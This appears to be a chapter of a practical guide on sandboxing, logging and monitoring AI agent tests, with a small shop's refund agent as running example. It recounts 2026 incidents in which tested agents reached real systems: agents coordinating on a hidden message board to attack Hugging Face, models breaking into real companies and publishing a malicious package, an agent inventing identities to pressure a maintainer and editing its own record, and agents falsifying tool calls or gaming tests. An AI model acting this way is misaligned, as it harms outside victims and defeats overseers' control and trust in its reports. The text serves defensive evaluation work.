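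Testers also need to choose fictional names carefully. In one of the July cases, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, which made it harder to tell what belonged to the exercise. Internet standards reserve a few domain endings, such as ".test" and ".example", that nobody can register, so a tester can use them for every invented company and for invented customers' email addresses. A made-up address at a popular email provider may well belong to someone, who would then receive any test message that got out of the sandbox.

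The sandbox still needs its barriers, because an instruction works only if the agent follows it. The Australian guidance cautions against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

### A sandbox for the refund agent

The shop's developer can now write a full specification. The numbers are invented, but they are of a reasonable size for a small company.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
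| Agent | The model, instructions and harness that the shop plans to use, with no approvals |
| Tools | Identity check, order lookup, refund up to $100, email, transfer to a clerk. No command line and no web search |
| Host | An ordinary container for each stand-in service |
| Network | The containers reach one another and nothing else. The harness reaches the containers and the model's API |
| Credentials | A payment key that only the mock service accepts. The model's key stays with the harness and expires after a day |
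| Stand-ins | The shop's own order software with 2,000 invented customers, a mock payment service, a mail server that stores messages without sending them, and a second model that plays the customer |
| Limits | One processor and half a gigabyte of memory per container. Forty tool calls and ten minutes per ticket. No automatic retries |
| State | The same copy of the database for every ticket, and exact software versions |
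| Tasks | 400 tickets: 340 ordinary ones, 40 on which the payment stalls, and 20 with a fraudster or with instructions hidden in the complaint |
| Scope | The two limits on refunds and email quoted above, which will also apply in real service |

Ordinary containers are enough because the agent can't run code. The money is better spent on network isolation. Before each batch of tests, a script tries to open the real payment company's address and an ordinary website, first from the harness and then from every container. If any attempt succeeds, the batch doesn't start. The script has to check the harness too because the tools' code runs there.

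If the agent makes a mistake on one stalled payment in ten, the developer has about a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.9^40) of seeing it at least once in 40 stalled payments.

The mock payment service is the least realistic part, so the developer should base its delays and error messages on the shop's logs. The simulated customer is also likely to be more articulate than real customers. Both weaknesses limit what the test can show about the agent, but neither makes the test less safe to run.

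### What changes for a high-risk cyber test

Suppose a laboratory wants to test whether a new model can break into a company's network. The laboratory has reduced the model's refusals, and the target is a fictional company with five computers.

The model needs a command line and hacking software, so the tooling axis has to be permissive and the other two axes have to be strict to compensate. The laboratory runs the agent's machine and each of the five targets as separate virtual machines, connected only to one another. Anthropic moved its own high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI now requires its strictest level of safeguards for all cyber-related work. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research as a result, and in August a significant number of its projects were still waiting to move to the new environments.

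The agent can't download anything, so the laboratory installs the hacking tools beforehand. It puts the answers and the scoring program in a container with no network connection, as METR recommends for hidden tests, because an agent skilled at hacking might otherwise break into it. The laboratory also assumes the harness could be attacked, because the harness processes text written by the same model.

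Preparation takes longer too. Someone has to complete the break-in offline to prove it is possible, and check that none of the five computers has the name of a real one. The prompt lists the five targets and puts everything else off limits. Anthropic and OpenAI also have their models probe the companies' own sandboxes for weaknesses, and Anthropic asks outside evaluators to do the same before they start. Under the Australian guidance, operators should also rehearse the emergency shutdown. A live monitor tracks the run.

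Strict isolation can interfere with the task. In one of METR's most restrictive configurations, the sandbox accepts every connection, then drops it if nothing is listening. An attacker normally begins by scanning a machine to see which ports, or network entrances, are open, but in this sandbox every port would appear open. METR tells testers to use a different configuration for tasks that depend on such scans. A laboratory that missed this instruction might wrongly conclude that the model was bad at reconnaissance.

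The largest loss is live internet access, which the UK institute had given its agents. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made after some agents used that access against real systems: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs its evaluations and their environments. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September. Anthropic still allows tests that need the internet, but first works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. A laboratory that can't has to test offline, and should report the result as what the model achieved with the tools already on the machine, since an attacker who can download a newer tool partway through may get further.

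## What happened when test environments failed to contain agents?

In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into real companies' systems and tried to deceive real people. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have each published a detailed account. OpenAI had cut its test environment off from the internet, but the agents found a way out. Anthropic believed its environments were also cut off, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access.

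Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### OpenAI: agents that found a way out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a specified weakness and has to turn that weakness into a working attack. It proves the attack worked by retrieving secret text called a "flag". OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that it had switched off the classifiers that block risky hacking requests in its products. The test also ran without the system prompts, automatic review of actions and monitoring of written reasoning that OpenAI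 uses elsewhere.

The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software packages from a shared internal server that could reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to training runs in May. One agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to reach them through the package server and failed, but left a file there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own.

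By the end of May, some agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and in early July their traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the agents' messages, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. A day later, the agents had another message board and another way out of the test environment.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new board. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

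Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents also entered accounts on four other services, using login details already exposed online. By July 19, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

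At first OpenAI thought the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. METR found that many of them already had a way to work out the flags. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have raised any agent's score.

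The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because its instructions didn't cover harming real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A few agents refused to take part, but METR found that over 90% joined in among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

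METR's investigation had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and agreed on seven questions with the company, which decided which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. They couldn't run the main model themselves, and they relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained tool calls that the agents under investigation had falsified, apparently as small trials. The broad account seems reliable because it draws on the messages as well as the transcripts, but the exact percentages are less certain.

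### Anthropic: a connection left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its old transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first results on July 30, and the company found a fourth incident in August. All four happened in exercises built by one outside partner, Irregular, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a flag.

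The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false, and set no limits on where it could search. The classifiers and monitoring that protect released models were off, though the models still had their safety training.

Anthropic considers the Claude Opus 4.7 incident the most harmful of the three it reported in July. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company's system was real but continued.

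Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an account, and at one point tried to find money for a phone number to register an email address. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

An internal research model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding no way to abort its task.

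### The UK institute: access granted on purpose

The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an existing one. As was standard in its cyber tests, the agents had internet access and the developers' classifiers were off.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some of them harmful, and left public notes offering to collaborate with other agents. Later agents found and used the accounts it had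 left behind.

The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. The institute stresses that the agents didn't escape. They ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack the institute's own systems. They had little reason to, because they could already reach the outside.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a milder case that also involved the open web. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's wrote 18,000 posts on a German message board to communicate during a web-retrieval task.

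### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had another escape on September 20, this time during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering of a restricted environment. OpenAI's monitoring caught the escape quickly, but the automatic shutdown failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The table compares this escape with the other cases.

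| Case | Who noticed first | How long it took | What the organisation paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face, which cut the agents off on July 13 | OpenAI's decisive alert came on July 19, 11 days after the agents regained internet access | ExploitGym on July 20, all use of the main model by July 25, and two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models |
| OpenAI, September | OpenAI's monitoring | 15 minutes to flag, then two and a half hours more before the run stopped | Reinforcement learning |
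| Anthropic | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | About three months for the earliest of the first three incidents, and seven for the fourth | All cyber evaluations, from July 23 |
| UK institute | Its security team, from unusual outgoing data | Three days from the start of the behaviour, then one hour from alert to full stop | All related evaluations, and internal access to the most capable models |

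OpenAI had earlier chances to act. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board. They advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The people who handled the server's collapse in early July didn't understand what the message board meant. Two weeks after the alert, the agents were running commands at Hugging Face.

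OpenAI has since calculated that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the June alert also reached people who could have acted on it. In September the company noticed within minutes, but the mechanism for stopping the run failed.

Outsiders did much to limit the damage. PyPI's security systems removed Claude's package, a volunteer maintainer rejected the malicious code, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. None of them had agreed to take part in a test. Among other victims, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations when it wrote its July report, and neither had detected the activity.

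### Was it the set-up or the models?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test's set-up. On this view, Claude believed the prompt and assumed that whatever it found was part of the exercise. The newest of the three models also stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

In September, Anthropic revised this view. It now thinks the models also interpreted evidence in biased ways that justified carrying on, and were reckless in continuing the task when this could cause harm. The company also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

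The best evidence for the change comes from reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Anthropic restarted the model partway through the incident and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Fresh copies of the model that saw individual tool results without the history were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. This suggests the model could interpret the signs correctly but tended not to during the task.

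The internal research model had stopped in the original run, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better. It had assumed that a real company was a legitimate target, but it went ahead significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That seems right, and it is compatible with the criticism of the models. The open connection explains how Claude could reach real companies, and Claude's biased reasoning helps explain why it kept attacking them. Closing the connection is enough if it was the whole problem, but if the models are also reckless, the problem will return wherever an agent needs real access to do its job, as most deployed agents do.

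In the OpenAI incident, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package server, so a wrong setting doesn't explain it. But OpenAI's decisions also contributed. It had given many agents the same credentials for the server and assigned them tasks that may have had no solution. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that a model had solved. Some of this difference may reflect how long agents work on hard problems, but it fits METR's finding that the agents looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks.

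Impossible tasks don't fully explain the misbehavior either. In several of the UK institute's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but in other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

The models also differed in how often they took unsanctioned actions under similar conditions. In the institute's tests, 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions, compared with 1 of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent and the comparison is rough. Still, we would expect a smaller gap if the actions were due only to how the tests were set up and run.

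AISI was initially unsure how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. On October 23, it published a further analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The title suggests that AISI sees the model's behaviour as part of the problem. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the incident periods.

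Researchers who studied the OpenAI case don't expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat, according to *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026).

### What carries over to other agents

These incidents don't show that a shop's refund agent, which keeps its safeguards and has nothing to attack, is likely to hack a supplier. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the ordinary ChatGPT harness and system prompt. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, and that the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. The companies ran these tests themselves, on incidents they already knew about, so the results probably overstate how well the safeguards would handle an unfamiliar one.

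The cases don't provide a usable failure rate either. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. The institute's rate was one in 12. All of the institute's runs had a working connection, but many of Anthropic's probably didn't, so Claude had no opportunity to break into real systems in those runs. Both counts also leave out dozens of incidents that METR has documented across the major AI companies, according to the news site The Decoder.

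The tendency to finish a task by any means does carry over, and it also appears in milder forms in office work. In a business evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. A network barrier would not have prevented this, because the agent was using the tools it was supposed to have.

Only OpenAI's agents got past sandbox barriers that were working as designed. The company had tested that sandbox beforehand, but its check couldn't cover flaws that nobody knew about. Stronger isolation helps but doesn't guarantee containment. When OpenAI later had its best models attack its rebuilt environments, they found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. A sandbox that contained last year's models may therefore fail to contain a stronger one.

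The incidents also exposed a gap in Anthropic's sandbox tests. Its checks before release hadn't led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has now added an exercise that can't be solved within its stated scope.

The shop can do the same on a small scale. One test ticket could require a refund that the agent's tools can't make, and an old note in the order record could contain what looks like a manager's password. The password would work only on the mock payment service. If the agent uses it instead of passing the ticket to a clerk, the developer has found the problem without the shop losing real money.

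## What must be recorded during a test?

If the refund agent uses the planted password, the developer finds out only if something recorded the login. The ticket's outcome may not reveal it, because the customer could get the right refund either way.

Scores based on outcomes are popular because they are easy to compute and let the agent choose its own route. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), for example, grades office tasks by the final state of the applications. But a shop that wants to remove approvals also needs to know what the agent did to reach that state.

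### Two refunds with the same ending

Suppose the shop requires the agent to check a customer's identity before opening an order or paying a refund, and to open only that customer's records. Here are two invented runs on the broken-lamp ticket.

| Seconds | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Checks the customer's identity: match | Opens the order of another customer with the same surname |
| 5 | Opens the customer's order: lamp, $60 | Opens the right customer's order: lamp, $60 |
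| 9 | Refunds $60: confirmed | Refunds $60: confirmed |
| 12 | Emails the customer | Checks the customer's identity: match |
| 15 | Closes the ticket | Emails the customer and closes the ticket |

Both runs end with one $60 refund, one verified customer, one email and a closed ticket, so a scorer that checks only those results passes both. But run B issued the refund before checking the customer's identity, so a fraudster would have had the money before the check failed. Run B also read a stranger's order. Reading doesn't change the database, so comparing the whole database before and after the run wouldn't reveal this. To detect both problems, the shop needs to record the tool calls in order.

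A score can also be too low. In a third run, the mock payment service crashes and the agent correctly passes the ticket to a clerk, but the scorer records a failure because it finds no $60 refund. Such cases may be common. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that, on three benchmarks, agents had met at least one obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. The obstacles won't have caused all of those failures, but a tester can't tell from the score which ones they caused.

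*Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes checking, before any scoring, for signs that a run is invalid, including hard errors, failed logins in the tools' output and missing data. If 20 of the shop's 400 tickets fail, eight of them because the mock service crashed, removing those eight raises the success rate from 95% to 96.9%. The developer should set the rule for removing runs before seeing the scores, and should keep the removed runs because the agent may have caused a crash itself, for example by flooding the payment service with requests.

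### Seven layers

A complete record has several layers, and each answers a question that the others can't.

| Layer | In the shop | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration and versions | The exact model, instructions, harness, tools, permissions and container builds | Whether the tested agent is the one the shop will deploy |
| Prompts and written reasoning | All the text the model received and wrote | What the agent had seen when it acted, and what reason it gave |
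| Tool calls | The arguments, result and time of each call | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Environment state | The database and payment records before and after | Whether the actions took effect, and what else changed |
| Host and network activity | Programs started, files changed, and all connections from the containers and the harness | Whether anything happened outside the tools |
| Interventions | Approvals, takeovers, blocked calls, retries, and limits on time or steps | Whether the agent stopped by itself |
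| Scoring | The scorer's version, the evidence it used, and any human corrections | Why the run passed |

The configuration is hard to record fully because testers can log the name of the model they requested and still not know exactly which model they tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights at the same address without notice, and that services reselling access to many models may serve different compressed versions under one name. Repeating a few fixed prompts every day would at least reveal large changes.

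A model's written reasoning may differ from what determined its actions, but it still helps distinguish a misunderstanding from a deliberate shortcut. In run B, it might show that the agent had confused two customers, or that it had decided to postpone the identity check because the payment service was slow.

Testers should record the environment's state so they can check the agent's account of what it did. Microsoft describes an agent that confirmed a customer's special request for a booking but left the field for it empty, so the customer would have discovered the mistake at check-in. The company built ThinkingBox, a testing system with 507 tasks, to catch such failures by inspecting what the agent leaves behind. *Agent-Diff* (2026) similarly compares the environment's state before and after a task. The comparison should cover more than the record the agent was supposed to change. If the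 shop compares the records of all 2,000 invented customers, it will also notice if the agent overwrote somebody else's address.

Interventions are easy to leave out of the record because many are automatic. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) points out that limits on steps and text can cut a trace short. The shop's sandbox allows 40 tool calls per ticket, so if an agent would have paid a second refund on its 41st call, the trace won't show it. The developer should count that run as unfinished.

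### The six classes of evidence

Singh and colleagues sort records by the part they play in an argument about safety. Their six classes correspond to the shop's layers roughly as follows:

- **Scenario records** show which situations the test covered. The shop keeps the 400 tickets, the starting database and the result for each ticket.
- **Platform records** are the configuration layer.
- **Execution traces** include the written reasoning, tool calls, host and network activity, and interventions.
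- **Ground-truth records** let a reviewer check the scoring against something independent, such as the payment records or a clerk's view of whether the refund was due.
- **Perturbation records** identify the faults and attacks that the tester introduced.
- **Governance records** link the test to its approved scope and to the decision that followed.

Test records mainly help prevent false conclusions. Without the platform records and the execution trace, reviewers can mistake a change in the surrounding software for an improvement in the agent. If testers check a detector only against its own labels, its results may match those labels perfectly and still miss unsafe states. Without the attack script, reviewers can't tell whether the agent resisted a strong attack or a weak one.

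The last two classes have no obvious place in the seven layers, so the shop has to add them. Perturbation records need particular care when faults affect individual tool calls, because an agent that makes more calls encounters more faults, as *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* notes. If the sandbox makes one call in ten stall, an agent that makes five calls per ticket encounters a stall on about 41% of tickets, while one that makes 20 calls encounters one on about 88%. The second agent could fail on more tickets just because it encounters more stalls. Logging each fault when it occurs lets the developer compare failures per stall.

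A governance record can be a single page stating who approved the test, which claim it was meant to support, who read the traces and what the shop decided. Singh and colleagues warn that without a record of the approved scope, a limited trial can be used to justify a deployment it never covered.

### One tool call, field by field

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, so that one company's analysis software can read another's records. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and identifiers that link it to the rest of the run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the fields for a request to a model and for the execution of a tool. In this format, the refund in run A could look like this:

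| Field | Value in run A | What it records | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 14:03:09.1 to 14:03:10.4 | When the call ran | Part of any span |
| Trace and parent identifiers | The run on the lamp ticket | Which run and step the call belongs to | Part of any span |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | The kind of operation | Required |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `pay_refund` | Which tool ran | Recommended |
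| `gen_ai.tool.description` | "Refund an order, up to $100" | The tool's description | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | `function` | The model supplies the parameters and other software carries out the action | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_7f3a` | Which of the model's requests this call answers | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Order 1182, $60 | What the agent asked for | Opt-in |
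| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Confirmation R-5520 | What came back | Opt-in |
| `error.type` | Empty here, `timeout` if the payment stalls | How the call failed | Required if the call fails |

The arguments and the result are the most useful fields for a safety review, but they are recorded only if the developer turns them on. Under the default settings, the shop could see that its agent called the refund tool and that the call took 1.3 seconds, but not the amount or the order. It could not tell a mistaken $90 refund from the correct $60 one.

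The span for a request to the model has similar gaps. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, and for settings such as the random seed, but OpenTelemetry leaves out the instructions and messages by default because they are often large and sensitive. It suggests recording them in full where the volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it, for example before a product goes live. A sandbox with invented customers fits that description.

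The tool span also has no field for the state of the database or for whether anyone approved the call. The shop can add its own fields for both, but other companies' software won't automatically recognize them.

These conventions are unfinished. In the version shown here, OpenTelemetry marks the error field as stable and all the `gen_ai` fields as "Development". Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions into a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release as of August 21. Wang writes for a company that sells software based on the conventions, but still advises against assuming that the names are final. A standard format is still worth using if the shop stores the version number with every trace and keeps the raw data, so that it can translate the field names later.

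### Protecting the record

The incidents of 2026 gave testers reason to doubt their own logs. In the UK institute's tests, one agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Some transcripts from the OpenAI case contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. When OpenAI rebuilt its crashed package server, it also erased the messages that agents had left there.

The shop's harness already keeps the trace out of the agent's reach. For more protection, it can send each event to storage that allows new entries but not changes or deletions. The mock payment service also keeps its own list of refunds. If the harness logged one refund and the payment service logged two, the developer knows that one of the records or the harness is faulty. An automatic retry, for example, would produce this mismatch.

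Developers can also make later edits detectable by storing in each entry a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, it will no longer match the hash stored in the next one, unless they recompute all the later hashes too. To guard against that, the developer can give the latest hash to somebody else at the end of each day.

None of this helps if a run is missing from the record. Singh and colleagues caution that leaving failed scenarios out of the final report can make a result seem to cover more than it does, even if all the remaining traces are genuine. The shop can number its runs before they start and then account for every one, including those that crashed or were abandoned.

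The machines' clocks should agree because the order of events often determines whether the agent broke a rule. In run A, the agent checked the customer's identity at second 2 and issued the refund at second 9. If the payment server's clock is eight seconds slow, its log puts the refund at second 1, and a reviewer who merges the two logs will conclude that the agent issued the refund before checking. The shop should set all its machines by the same time source and log any remaining differences. Putting the tool call's identifier in both logs also helps, because reviewers can then match the entries without relying on time.

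A packet capture is a copy of the traffic crossing a network. It's made independently of the harness, so it includes connections that never went through a tool, which the harness can't record. Encryption usually hides the content, but the capture still shows when a machine connected, where to, and roughly how much data it sent. The shop's sandbox permits very few destinations, so any other destination in the capture means the containment has failed, even if the trace looks fine. After its incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that both it and its partner could have reviewed their transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

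Testers may need these records many months after a run. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026 and came to light in August, so deleting logs after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence. For text, storage cost is a weak reason to delete early. Kapoor and colleagues collected 2.5 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from 21,730 runs, which is about 115,000 tokens, or roughly half a megabyte, per run. At that size, the shop's 400 traces would need about 200 megabytes. Packet captures and copies of whole disks take up much more space, so the shop might keep those in full only for flagged runs. Laws on record-keeping may also set a minimum period.

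### Privacy and confidentiality

The more complete a record is, the more harm it can do if it leaks. A trace may contain customers' addresses, business secrets, or a working password the agent came across. Using invented customers in a sandbox avoids most of this problem, but it returns when the shop adds real tickets from its shadow runs.

One arrangement OpenTelemetry describes is to store sensitive text separately and keep only a reference to it in the trace. An engineer can then study timing and errors without seeing a customer's letter, while a reviewer with extra permission can open it.

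Removing names is another option, but careless redaction can hide the violation. If the shop replaces every customer's name and number with "removed", a reviewer of run B can no longer tell that the agent opened another customer's order. Consistent false names work better because the reviewer can still see that customer 17 wrote the complaint and the agent opened customer 52's order.

Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can check. Kapoor and colleagues published all their agents' logs. Anthropic published one lightly redacted transcript, from the Claude Mythos 5 incident, and withheld the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked. This is reasonable, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's account and METR's investigation for the other six runs.

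### What reading the traces changed

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks at a cost of about $40,000. They analysed 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find behaviour matching written criteria. In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the automatic tests. On two benchmarks, the agents' final answers broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed tasks.

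The transcripts also showed agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. Benchmarks for web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details while failing, so a shop couldn't tell from the score which kind of agent it had.

The clearest change to a published result came from a separate analysis of an airline customer-service benchmark. One agent supplied with the benchmark had real test tasks among the worked examples in its instructions, so it had seen some of the answers. The researchers found this after paying for the runs and removed that agent's results.

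Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *BizAgentBench*, built the check on the agent's route into the score. Their 50 tasks come from the procedures of a large payments company. A run succeeds only if it meets three conditions:

Success = *G* and *P* and *F*

*G* means that the agent achieved the goal, *P* that it kept the rules throughout, and *F* that it left protected records alone and caused no prohibited side effects. In one example, an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent that pays out all $60 has broken the rule, even if a refund restores the balance before the final check. Similarly, in four runs with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent reached its goal and finished above the required reserve but had fallen below it along the way.

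In three attempts at each of the 50 tasks, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B achieved the goal in 63 runs (42.0%) but met all three conditions in only 49 (32.7%). So about two in nine of the runs that achieved the goal broke a rule, which scoring only the outcome would have missed. The best model, Claude Opus 5, met all three conditions in 64.0% of runs. Zhao and colleagues checked the runs with ordinary programs instead of an AI judge, so anyone with the records can repeat the scoring. This works for rules such as a minimum balance, but it would be hard to write a program that decides whether an email to a customer was misleading.

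An agent's traces can change a great deal while its score barely changes. *CatchBench* (2026) cites an audit in which Zhou and colleagues compared agents with and without an added "skill" on 49 software tasks. They recorded 522 effects on behaviour, while the pass rate changed by 0.3 percentage points. Some of those differences might also appear between two runs of an unchanged agent, and many were probably harmless, but a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the skill did almost nothing.

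*From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the diagnosis by linking the errors in a trace to the failures they lead to. Its annotated traces contain 391 errors and 125 failures, or about three errors for each failure, so the last mistake before a bad outcome may not be the one to fix. Planning was the largest category, at just under 20% of errors. The customer-service traces had a median of 14 events, while the longest programming trace had 250.

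AI reviewers also miss errors. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* cites the REFLECT study, which made controlled changes to agents' traces and found that AI judges often failed to detect fine-grained failures. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of Docent's flags by hand, which shows how many flags were correct but not how many bad runs went unflagged. Testers can estimate how many errors a reviewer misses by planting known ones. If they hide 20 faulty traces in a batch and the reviewer finds 15, it probably also misses about a quarter of the real errors of the same kind.

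The shop may not need an AI reviewer for its first batch. At three minutes per trace, a person can read all 400 in 20 hours. Once the agent is live and handling 100 tickets a day, reading every trace would take five hours a day, so the sandbox is the best opportunity for a person to read everything.

### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic had far too many transcripts for people to read. It began its first search on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and looked at 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day and had identified three incidents by the next. It notified its evaluation partner and the affected organisations on July 27.

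To finish quickly, Anthropic relied on AI agents to search for the relevant material. The agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, and they contained the fourth incident.

The failure seems to have been in choosing which transcripts to examine. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection, so nobody could identify the affected runs from the documented settings. If each run's record had listed its actual network connections, a simple database query would probably have found the runs that reached the internet.

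Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, reinforcement learning environments and the logs of subagents. The first stage scanned for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would take a person about 77 working years at one minute each.

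The second search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly reassuring about large, obvious break-ins, but four known cases are a weak test of a search. A method that missed a third of all such incidents would still have about a 20% chance of finding all four. When Anthropic ran the scan, it also already knew what those incidents looked like. And the first stage relied on signs in the transcripts, so it could have missed a connection that left no address in the text. If someone had kept a network log, it could reveal such a connection.

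## How are tests watched and stopped while they run?

Anthropic's searches found break-ins that had ended weeks or months earlier. By then the company could only notify the victims and repair its test environments. To intervene in time, a tester needs a live monitor, a program (often another AI model) that reviews a run as it happens and can stop it.

Reviewing a log afterwards has advantages because the reviewer can see the whole run and the final state of every system, and has no deadline. A live monitor has to judge an unfinished run, sometimes within seconds, and a wrong decision to stop spoils the test. For example, a clerk who reads the shop's traces the next morning can easily see that the agent paid a refund twice. A live monitor can hold back the second payment, but only if it recognises the duplicate before the request reaches the payment service.

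Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for common faults. A reviewer who reads 5% of the transcripts will soon notice an error that occurs in one run in ten, but has only a 5% chance of picking the single run in which an agent broke into a company.

### From the first detector to a person

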